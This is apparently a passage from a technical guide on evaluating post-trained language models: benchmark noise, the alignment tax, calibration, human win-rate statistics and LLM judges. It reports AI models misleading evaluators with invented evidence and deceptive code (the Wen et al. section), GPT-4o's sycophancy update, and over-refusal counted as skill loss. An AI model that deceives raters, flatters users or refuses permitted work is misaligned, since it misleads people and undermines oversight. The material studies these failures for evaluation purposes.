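*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much this noise differs between tests. Over three runs of the same model, the standard deviation averaged 1.48 points on GPQA (difficult science questions), 0.25 on MATH and 0.16 on PopQA (factual recall). Chance could therefore explain a gap of 4 points between two single runs on GPQA, but would rarely produce a gap of even half a point on PopQA. Testing also used between 10% and 20% of the team's compute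 while it was developing its 7-billion-parameter recipe, so a developer may prefer to run tests that need little compute at every checkpoint and the full set only on serious candidates.

### What InstructGPT lost and recovered

Ouyang and colleagues called the fall in benchmark scores an "alignment tax". The table gives results for their largest models, which have 175 billion parameters, with worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP test whether a model can answer questions about a passage, HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the most plausible continuation of a text, and BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a reference.

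| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

Most of the losses on SQuADv2, DROP and translation seem to come from reinforcement learning, whereas the loss on HellaSwag was already present after supervised fine-tuning. This division is approximate because the PPO runs started from a slightly different supervised model, but it shows why developers should test the model that reward optimisation starts from as well as the original pretrained model.

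The last column shows the team's remedy, which was to keep training on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. The team added the term $\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$ to the usual objective of reward minus KL penalty, where $z$ is a passage of pretraining text and $\lambda$ sets the term's weight. The objective therefore falls if the policy becomes worse at predicting such passages. This recovered all of the lost performance on SQuADv2 and HellaSwag and about three-quarters of it on DROP and translation, and raters did not like the answers any less.

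Strengthening the KL penalty preserved skills less well than mixing pretraining text into the training. Ouyang and colleagues raised the penalty to 100 times its default value in a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The reward dropped sharply, yet SQuADv2 and DROP scores never fully recovered. This is probably because the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model only on the training prompts, while pretraining text covers a much wider range of inputs.

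Mixing in pretraining text did not prevent skill loss indefinitely. When the team trained the small model for twice as long, its scores on DROP and SQuADv2 started above GPT-3's but gradually fell slightly below. A developer who tested only an early checkpoint would have seen an improvement over GPT-3 and missed the later decline.

### Separating real losses from artefacts

A lower score can also mean that the policy has changed how it presents its answers. DROP and SQuADv2 use F1, which is twice the number of words an answer shares with the target, divided by the total number of words in both. If the target is "25 to 44", that exact answer scores 1. "People aged 25 to 44 came second" is equally correct but scores $2 \times 3/(7+3) = 0.6$.

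In the InstructGPT results, the supervised model scored 15.8 on DROP without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3. With examples, which show the expected format, the two were almost level, so the supervised model had probably kept the skill but phrased its answers differently. The PPO model remained 7.5 points behind GPT-3 even with examples, so format is a less convincing explanation for its loss.

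Newer graders have similar problems. When the Olmo team tested Rnj-1 Instruct on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, it scored 16.1, although its developer, Essential AI, had reported 43.3. Rnj-1 tends to write code even when nobody asks for it, and the team's tests did not run code in answers to mathematics or chat prompts. The team left the model out of its comparison. During a training run, a developer can instead read a sample of the newly failed answers and, if the grader marked them wrongly, correct it and regrade every checkpoint.

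A policy that has learned to reason at greater length may appear to have lost mathematical ability because the length limit cuts off more of its answers. To check for this, the developer should rerun the questions whose answers were cut off, with a higher limit. Leaving those questions out would bias the result, because hard questions tend to get longer answers.

Refusals also need to be counted separately from wrong answers. For example, a starting model might attempt all 1,000 questions on a test and get 70% right, while the checkpoint refuses 60 and gets 65% right overall. The checkpoint was then right on 650 of the 940 questions it attempted, or 69%, so nearly all the apparent skill loss is over-refusal. The refusals still harm users, but fixing them requires changing the safety data rather than adding more mathematics training.

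### Preference training can also improve skills

Skill loss is not inevitable. Lambert cites Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024, in which the DPO stage made the model chattier but also improved its mathematics, coding and instruction following compared with the supervised checkpoint. Olmo 3 followed a similar sequence of stages. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model after each one, averaged over three runs:

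| Test | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| AlpacaEval (judged chat, length-controlled) | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

DPO improved mathematics and factual recall along with chat. Reinforcement learning, which used automatic checkers for mathematics, code and instruction following and an LLM judge for chat, then improved the checkable skills further. But the PopQA score fell by 6.6 points, far more than the noise on that test. It is unclear from the scores whether the model had forgotten the facts or become less willing to state them. The unweighted average of all 20 reported scores rose by 3.3 points over the same stage, so a developer who looked only at the average would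 have missed the loss.

The Olmo team ranked its reinforcement learning checkpoints by average score. When checkpoints tied, it gave more weight to tests on which longer answers bring no advantage. It also analysed answer length and tried each candidate on informal questions, which it called a "vibe test", to find faults that the benchmarks missed.

According to Lambert, the team released a checkpoint that scored better on mathematics, code and reasoning instead of one that maximised judged chat scores. The published results fit this account. Reinforcement learning raised the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model's score on the 2024 AIME from 35.2 to 67.8, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 69.7 to 59.8. Whether that is a good trade depends on what users want, and a developer building a companion for casual conversation might reasonably have kept the earlier checkpoint.

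A lower score at an intermediate stage may also be worth accepting. When the Olmo team limited how much longer the preferred answers in its DPO data could be than the rejected ones, the model scored lower on mathematics. But after reinforcement learning, the model trained with this limit performed better than the version trained without it. The team suspects that shorter answers let the 7-billion-parameter model do more reasoning within the fixed maximum length used in reinforcement learning.

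### Forgetting under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may preserve old skills better than supervised fine-tuning. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *Retaining by Doing*. Their experiments indicated that the better retention came from on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself generates during training, rather than from the KL penalty. Reinforcement learning makes some of these answers more probable, so the model can improve on a new task with little change to its other behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning pulls the model towards text it might rarely have written.

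*RL's Razor* (2025) reports that, in experiments with moderately large language models and toy models, forgetting depended on how far the trained model had moved from the original, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. On-policy training tends to find solutions close to the original model, even without a penalty on divergence.

This appears to conflict with Ouyang and colleagues' finding that a stronger KL penalty didn't restore the lost skills. One possible explanation is that KL divergence predicts forgetting when methods learn the same task in different ways, but penalising it can't protect every skill. A method that forgets less may also still lose some skills. *RL's Razor* leaves open whether its result holds for the largest models, and did not test reinforcement learning on data from slightly older versions of the policy, which is how the Olmo team trained. KL divergence is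 therefore a useful early warning, but it can't replace capability tests.

The choice of training prompts also affects skill loss. When the Olmo team trained only on instruction-following prompts, higher IFEval scores came with lower AlpacaEval scores. Training on a mixture of tasks gave a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high. The mixed run earned a lower training reward on each type of task than the specialised runs did, so choosing between them by reward would have favoured the narrower policies.

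### Confidence and diversity

Accuracy tests can miss a decline in calibration, which is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. To measure it, the developer groups answers by confidence, using either the probability the model gives its answer or a confidence level that it states. The expected calibration error is

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_k - \mathrm{conf}_k\big|,$$

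where group $k$ contains $n_k$ of the $n$ answers, with accuracy $\mathrm{acc}_k$ and average confidence $\mathrm{conf}_k$. Imagine a model that is 90% confident on half the questions and 50% confident on the rest, and right exactly that often. Its accuracy is 70% and its calibration error is zero. If training makes it 90% confident on every question without changing any answers, accuracy stays at 70% but the error rises to 0.2. Users can then no longer tell which answers to check.

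OpenAI's 2023 technical report found such a decline in GPT-4, whose calibration error on a set of multiple-choice questions rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues found a related change in confidence in InstructGPT. They measured how evenly models divided probability between paired sentences, one of which expressed a stereotype. The entropy of that choice, which is 1 bit for an even split, was 0.41 for GPT-3, 0.33 after PPO and 0.41 again when PPO included pretraining text. These pairs have no correct answer, so the fall shows greater certainty but not necessarily worse calibration.

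A policy can also become less diverse, giving nearly the same answer each time. For open questions, developers can draw several answers to each prompt and measure how similar they are. For checkable problems, a common measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a policy has a 30% chance of solving each problem on each attempt, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is $1 - 0.7^8$, or 94%. A policy that always solves half the problems and never solves the others scores 50% on both, so it is more accurate on a single attempt but gains nothing from repeated attempts.

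A model's entropy can fall without a loss of useful diversity. After DPO, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model had lower entropy but higher pass@k on AIME problems for up to 32 attempts. It had apparently stopped producing some poor answers while keeping alternative routes to correct ones.

### Saturated and contaminated tests

A saturated test, on which models score close to the maximum, can reveal a collapse. But a model could lose much of its ability on hard problems and still pass most of the test's questions, because they are so easy for it. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model scored between 95.6 and 96.2 on MATH at every stage, while its score on the 2025 AIME rose from 66.2 to 78.1. A loss of the same size on hard problems might also not have shown up in its MATH scores. Developers need some questions that the starting model answers correctly about half the time.

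A test is contaminated when its questions or answers have entered the training data. A policy may then keep giving memorised solutions after its ability to solve similar problems has declined. Its score may also fall because it has forgotten memorised answers, even though the skill is intact.

The Olmo team removed post-training examples that shared at least half of a test question's eight-word sequences, with exceptions for generic phrases and mathematical symbols. This filter can miss paraphrases, and it doesn't stop a policy from practising the same kind of task that a test uses. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning prompts used types of instruction from IFEval, so the team also reported IFBench, whose test instructions it had kept out of training. For mathematics, a developer can change the numbers in old problems and recalculate the answers. If the starting model does equally well on both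 versions but a checkpoint does much worse on the altered one, the checkpoint has probably lost some skill that its score on the original test doesn't show.

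## Human win rate

Capability tests only work for questions with checkable answers. For advice, explanations and most conversation, the most direct measurement is the human win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer a checkpoint's answer to a fixed baseline's. Every judgement costs money, so developers usually reserve this measurement for a few checkpoints. The result depends on the prompts, baseline, raters and instructions, so a percentage means little unless these are reported with it.

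### Setting up the comparison

The developer draws prompts at random from the uses they expect, leaving out any that appeared in training. Curated prompts can make differences easier to detect. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found that results varied less from prompt to prompt on MT-Bench, a curated set, than in open voting on Chatbot Arena. But a win rate on curated prompts may not carry over to ordinary use.

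The baseline can be the starting model, an earlier release or text written by people, and its answers should stay the same for every checkpoint. If the baseline is weak, every checkpoint beats it nearly all the time, so the win rate has little room to rise. A flawed baseline can also mislead, because beating it may prove little. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), raters scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. The first three sentences of an article averaged 6.23, while the reference summary averaged 5.54. Among 20 examined cases in which raters had strongly preferred the three sentences, 13 reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that was not in the article. The references came from the news sites' highlights, which editors often write for people who have already seen the headline.

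Comparing two checkpoints directly is a more efficient way to choose between them than comparing each with the baseline. If the two win rates against the baseline are independent and close to 50%, the direct comparison needs about a quarter as many judgements for the same precision.

Raters should not know which model wrote which answer, and software should randomise which answer appears on the left. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic experiment in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. If the checkpoint's answer always appeared on the right, a similar bias would raise its win rate. If the order is random, the bias adds noise but favours neither model on average.

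### What the instructions decide

Stiennon and colleagues told raters to judge how faithfully a summary conveyed a Reddit post to someone who would read only the summary. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, conciseness and style. Raters also wrote down what they thought each summary meant before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities they might not have noticed afterwards. For news articles, the team asked them to focus less on how smoothly the sentences flowed. The same summaries could have received a different win rate if the instructions had ranked style first.

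Suppose a checkpoint's answers about medicines are friendlier than the baseline's but contain more wrong doses. Raters asked which answer they would rather receive might choose the checkpoint 58% of the time, while raters told to look up every dose might choose it 44% of the time. Both results are valid but measure different things. The instruction to prefer less evasive replies, described earlier, similarly affected harmlessness scores. Developers should therefore publish the instructions given to raters with the win rate.

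Raters' standards can change even if the instructions do not. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues had raters compare their supervised model's summaries with the human-written ones in most batches. The preference between the two stayed roughly constant. If it had moved by 6 points, a 6-point gain for a new checkpoint might have come from a change in the raters' standards.

### The margin of error

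For $n$ independent comparisons without ties, a win rate $p$ has the standard error

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and the 95% interval is $p \pm 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions with every result. A win rate of 55% from 400 comparisons has a standard error of 2.5 points and an interval from about 50% to 60%, so it is only just distinguishable from an even result. An interval of plus or minus 2 points requires about 2,400 comparisons.

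Even 2,400 comparisons are too few to detect a true win rate of 52% reliably. The measured rate would fall above 52% about half the time and below it the other half, so the interval would exclude 50% in only about half of such studies. The probability of detecting a real difference is called statistical power. For a true win rate that differs from 50% by $\delta$, 80% power requires approximately

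$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.25}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

comparisons. For 90% power the numerator is 2.63, the figure Lee uses.

| True win rate | Comparisons for 80% power | Comparisons for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 200 | 260 |

*Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) reports that human evaluations of summaries typically covered only 50 to 100 items. When two systems differed by 1 to 2 points on an automatic measure, statistical power was about 0.20 with 100 items and about 0.50 with 500.

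Lee stresses that an inconclusive comparison does not show that two models are equally good. Even on Chatbot Arena, 17.6% of model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes had win rates within 10 points of even, and neighbouring checkpoints are often closer in quality than the models on a public leaderboard. Lee suggests estimating the difference from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements, then calculating how many more are needed. In Lee's example, a pilot result of 56% from 50 judgements implies a total of 731. But the 95% interval for that pilot runs from 42% to 70%, so that total is very uncertain. A safer approach is to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and calculate the number of judgements from that.

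### Ties

Developers can count a tie as half a win or leave it out. If a checkpoint wins 25% of comparisons, ties 60% and loses 15%, its win rate is 55% by the usual definition and 62.5% without the ties. The higher figure hides the fact that most raters saw no difference. When ties count as half, the standard error becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{w + t/4 - p^2}{n}},$$

where $w$ is the share of wins, $t$ the share of ties and $p = w + t/2$. For 400 comparisons with these results, it is 1.6 points instead of 2.5, because ties vary less than wins and losses do.

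Leaving out ties gives a larger lead but also a larger standard error, and the evidence that the checkpoint is better is about equally strong with or without them. Lee's formula counts only decisive judgements, so a developer who expects 20% ties should collect 25% more comparisons than it gives.

### Several raters per comparison

Raters often disagree. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, two raters chose the same summary about 73% of the time in the main evaluation. Two raters choosing at random would agree half the time, so developers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

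$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c},$$

where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ the agreement expected by chance. Here $\kappa = (0.73 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.46$.

Raters may disagree because they are careless or because the answers are nearly equal in quality. The researchers themselves agreed with one another on about 80% of the easiest comparisons but only 65% of the hardest, in which both summaries came from the same policy. Agreement rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons.

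Collecting three judgements per comparison and taking the majority raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. This helps when individual labels matter, but for estimating a win rate, the money is usually better spent on new prompts. If a developer collects 1,200 judgements and the checkpoint wins 55%, the margin of error is 2.8 points with 1,200 prompts. With 400 prompts and three raters each, it is about 3.9 points if the raters agree as often as they did in this study. The margin is larger because judgements of the same pair partly repeat one another.

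Treating those 1,200 judgements as independent would therefore make the result look more certain than it is. A simple remedy is to average the three judgements on each prompt and calculate the standard error from the 400 averages. Miller gives a more general formula for grouped data and reports that on one reading test the correct standard error was three times the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. If so, the intervals should be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

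The same paper adapts Kaplan's 2026 method, which includes two checks that also suit human comparisons. A null test compares two samples from the same model, so the win rate should be close to 50%. A positive control is a comparison whose correct result is known in advance. Stiennon and colleagues created a similar comparison by asking raters to improve summaries with small edits. A separate group preferred the edited version 84% of the time.

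If raters chose the worse answer 16% of the time by chance, a true win rate of 60% would appear as $0.6 \times 0.84 + 0.4 \times 0.16$, or about 57%. Random mistakes like these make a real difference look smaller, so detecting it takes about twice as many comparisons. A worse checkpoint can appear better only if the errors favour one side, or by luck in a small sample.

### People judging increasingly optimised summaries

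Stiennon and colleagues ran an early human test of overoptimisation. They trained several policies against the same reward model with different KL penalties, so some moved much further from the starting model than others. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts.

Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters liked them less, although the reward model predicted the opposite. Eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences. One policy had a KL divergence of about 250 nats, whereas the two main policies that the team evaluated in the end had 14 and 18.

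The smaller of those final policies, with 1.3 billion parameters, beat the human-written summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. The same training method could therefore clearly improve or clearly damage a policy, depending on how far training went. The experiment covered short summaries of Reddit posts and used an early reward model, so its peak cannot be transferred to another run. But it used real people, unlike the later simulations by Gao and colleagues.

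The raters in this experiment could see what was wrong with a summary because summaries are short and the raters could read the whole post.

### When raters approve wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF on tasks where errors are harder to find. In the question-answering task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who mostly described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes to decide whether the chosen answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF.

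The team trained one question-answering policy on a general reward model, based on Chatbot Arena votes, and another on a reward model made for this task. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The team used this reward to imitate evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
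|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three settings. The last row covers only questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, so changes in the number of correct answers don't affect it. Evaluators put no less effort into judging the trained models. They used the full three minutes for the questions and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

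The answers and the evaluators' comments suggest how the policies misled the evaluators. After training, wrong answers to questions contained more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Programs were harder to read and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. In one example, the trained model's wrong program passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's wrong program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easier to find.

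Later work has cast doubt on the training setup. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), found that the policy had seen only the beginning of each passage. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the shortened text lacked enough information to answer the question, according to GPT-4o. The reward models had not seen the passage at all. The policy could therefore still learn to sound correct, but had little chance of learning to answer correctly. In their reproduction of the original training, the policy answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

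Chandna and colleagues then gave the policy and the general reward model the full passages, switched to a newer base model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. Next, they kept the other changes but again shortened the policy's passages and hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as the reward rose. They also found that about a third of the programming prompts had been cut off, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study.

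In a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original team argues that many developers truncate text in this way, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates raters who have no time to check a long document. That may be a fair model of some rating work, but the 2024 paper did not describe it. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces misleading policies.

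It is better evidence about how well human approval measures accuracy. The human evaluators did have the passage, and they still approved more wrong answers after training. Whatever made the policies more persuasive, human approval rose even though they had not become more accurate. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern in a separate experiment. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, but on a benchmark about products for sale, unverified claims, weasel words, empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements) all became more frequent.

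### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Offline evaluations, which included mathematics, coding, chat and personality, generally looked good. In small A/B tests, which compare the reactions of users given the new model with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy because some testers were more concerned about the change in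 tone and style. No deployment evaluation tracked sycophancy either. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the positive results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B tests also used thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so a policy that had learned to please users would naturally do well on them. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses more generally how preference data can make a reward favour agreement and change a model's behaviour.

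In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not give the size of the A/B result or separate the effects of the individual changes.

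### Paid raters, experts and live users

Paid raters can all follow the same instructions and judge the same pairs, which makes win rates easy to compare between checkpoints. But they did not ask the question and will not act on the answer, so they may have no strong preference. In Wu's study, 50 people chose between pairs of AI responses. On some trials, the next page presented the response they had rejected as their choice and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps.

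A plausible written reason is therefore poor evidence of a considered preference, although the raters' original choices were not necessarily random, since each swap came after the choice. A better check is to show raters some pairs twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count how often their choice changes.

Removing inconsistent raters can change the results. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing them from RLHF data reversed the majority's judgement of whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not improve their reward model. Developers who filter raters should set the rule before seeing the results and report the win rate with and without the filter.

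Experts can detect errors that other raters miss and, as the GPT-4o case shows, notice problems that the formal evaluations do not measure. Their written comments are often more useful than their votes. Experts are also expensive and few, so their win rates have wide margins of error. They do not always agree, either. On one set of summaries, the researchers in Stiennon's team agreed with each other 73% of the time and with their trained raters 77% of the time. Experts who design a model may also share its developer's idea of a good answer.

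Live users know what they wanted from an answer, and their prompts are real. But only some of them leave ratings, usually before they know whether the advice worked. A user may give a thumbs-up to a wrong diagnosis because it was reassuring. If the new model changes who keeps using the product or what they ask, the prompts are no longer the same for both models. Assigning users to models at random avoids comparing different kinds of people, but users can still rate a wrong answer highly because it is pleasant.

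Live users and experts should have separate win rates. If live users prefer a checkpoint 58% of the time and experts prefer it 45% of the time, an average near 50% would hide the disagreement between them.

### Whether better rating solves the problem

The raters in these findings may have had too little time or information, and there is good evidence for this explanation. In an earlier project, raters had liked summaries that the researchers considered poor, so Stiennon and colleagues trained their raters, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave regular feedback. Raters and researchers then agreed often for such a subjective task.

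The study by Wen and colleagues also partly supports the reply. People without time limits had determined the correct answers to the reading questions and written the full sets of program tests. So people with enough time could identify the errors that evaluators missed in three or ten minutes. When the team trained policies on actual correctness instead of an imitation of human judgement, accuracy improved and the policies misled evaluators far less often.

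More time alone may not be enough for evaluators to catch errors. The programming evaluators spent over nine minutes per program and could run tests, but their error rate still rose by 14 points. The benchmark's own tests, an average of 34 per problem, would have helped them more than extra time. Many open questions have no equivalent tests. Careful checking also changes what the win rate measures, since few users will spend half an hour verifying a reply.

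A practical compromise is to keep the ordinary comparison and have experts check the facts in a random sample of the pairs. Suppose they find 60 pairs for an early checkpoint, and 60 for a later one, in which only the baseline's answer is correct. If raters wrongly prefer the early checkpoint in 21 of its pairs and the later one in 36, their error rate on these pairs has risen from 35% to 60%. The later checkpoint's errors are probably harder to notice, even if its overall win rate is still 55%. To rule out a change in the kind of question as the cause, the developer should repeat the calculation on prompts that both checkpoints answered wrongly.

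## Automated judges compared with human raters

Human comparisons are too slow and expensive to repeat at every checkpoint, so developers often use an LLM judge instead. The judge reads a prompt with two answers, one from the checkpoint and one from the baseline, and replies which is better or that they tie. The developer then swaps the answers and asks again, because judges can favour an answer because of its position. The checkpoint's win rate under the judge is the average over all prompts and both orders, with ties again counted as half a win.

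With 2,000 prompts, the margin of error is about 2 points, but it accounts only for the choice of prompts. Developers need the judge and human raters to label the same comparisons to find out how far their preferences differ.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose people and a judge each label 100 comparisons, with no ties:

| | People prefer checkpoint | People prefer baseline | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
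| Judge prefers checkpoint | 60 | 15 | 75 |
| Judge prefers baseline | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The raw agreement is 75%, but a judge that always chose the checkpoint would score 70%. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, which here is $0.75 \times 0.70 + 0.25 \times 0.30 = 0.60$, so $\kappa = (0.75 - 0.60)/(1 - 0.60) = 0.375$. A judge that always chose the checkpoint would have a kappa of zero.

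Neither figure measures the error in the judge's win rate. Here the checkpoint's win rate is 75% with the judge and 70% with human raters. The two are close because the judge's 15 errors in the checkpoint's favour and 10 against it mostly cancel out. If all 25 errors had favoured the checkpoint, raw agreement would still be 75%, but the judge's win rate would be 95%.

Disagreement among raters also limits how often a judge can agree with them. In the summarisation study by Stiennon and colleagues, two raters agreed about 73% of the time. If each rater independently votes with the majority view with probability $q$, two raters agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, and 73% agreement implies that $q$ is about 0.84. Even a judge that always chose the majority's answer would therefore match a single rater's vote only about 84% of the time, though this is more often than two raters agree with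 each other.

Some reference labels also make it harder to compare automated judges with human raters. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares many judge designs, but its human annotators did not always agree with each other, and the reference labels for one task came partly from a consensus of judges. A judge's agreement with such labels is weak evidence that it agrees with people.

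The best-known agreement figure comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which used preferences from 58 experts and thousands of Chatbot Arena users. It reported that strong automated judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. The models in the study ranged from LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were probably easy. Two neighbouring checkpoints are usually much closer in quality.

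Recent results depend heavily on the task. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 compare pairs of answers to Chatbot Arena prompts. GPT-5's choices matched the reference labels about 81% of the time, but these labels were previously released scores rather than fresh human votes, and some pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer.

Judges did much worse on subtle differences. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed people two versions of an answer that differed only in where an advertisement appeared. They then asked eight frontier models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to predict whether people had chosen the first version, the second or a tie. The models were right 44% to 48% of the time when the advertisement had a sponsorship label and 46% to 50% when it did not, compared with 33% for random guessing. Advertising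 is a narrow test, and three-way accuracy is not comparable with the 80% figure. But people's preferences were somewhat predictable, since a model with only 8 billion parameters reached 51% and 56% in the two conditions after training on human comparisons.

### Order bias, self-preference and shared errors

Ai and colleagues also swapped the two versions and checked whether each judge's verdict changed accordingly. Even the most consistent judge was inconsistent on 24% of comparisons, and the average was 31%.

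Suppose a judge chooses the checkpoint's answer in both orders for 38% of prompts, the baseline's in both orders for 32%, and whichever answer comes first for the remaining 30%. The checkpoint's win rate is 68% if its answers always come first and 38% if they always come second. Averaging the two orders gives 53%, which removes the advantage of position but counts 30% of the prompts as ties. A judge can also choose the worse answer in both orders.

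Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers or those of closely related models. A high win rate for a related model does not prove this bias, because the model may be better. Human votes can separate the two explanations. Suppose people give a related model and an unrelated model the same 52% win rate, while the judge gives them 60% and 55%. The judge overrates both, but it overrates the related model by 5 percentage points more.

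In a training run, the checkpoint and the baseline often come from the same starting model, so the judge's self-preference may initially cancel out. This bias can return if the reward comes from a model related to the judge, much like the preference leakage described earlier.

Combining several judges helps only with errors that they don't share. In the advertising study, pairs of judges agreed only moderately on individual answers (average kappa about 0.4), but their average preferences leaned the same way. People preferred the advertisement at the end of the answer when it had a sponsorship label, and late in the body of the answer when it did not. Seven of the eight judges ranked the end highest in both cases. A majority vote cancels some disagreements over individual answers but keeps this shared preference. The vote of all eight judges was less accurate than the small model trained on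 human comparisons.

### Judges that score well but choose badly

A judge can agree well with reference labels overall and still be poor at choosing the best of several answers to one prompt. Landesberg tested this with 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and four answers to each. GPT-5 scored every answer separately from 0 to 100, and the highest-scoring answer won, with ties broken at random. The measure of success was recovery:

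$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{judge's choice} - \text{random choice}}{\text{best choice} - \text{random choice}},$$

where each term is the average reference score of the chosen answers. If random choice averages 0.60, perfect choice 0.80 and the judge's choice 0.64, recovery is 20%.

The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, which many developers would find acceptable. But recovery was only 21%, and the judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

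Most of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts got better answers from every model, and these differences accounted for 81% of the variation in reference scores and 74% in the judge's. A judge that gives higher scores to answers to easy questions, which tend to be good, can reach a high correlation without identifying the best of four answers to the same question. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation fell to 0.27.

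Ties made the choice harder, because the judge used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores in 67% of comparisons. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking the judge directly which was better reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%. Easy pairs that included a deliberately unhelpful answer inflate that recovery figure. Direct comparison did not always help when there were four answers and a limited number of judge calls.

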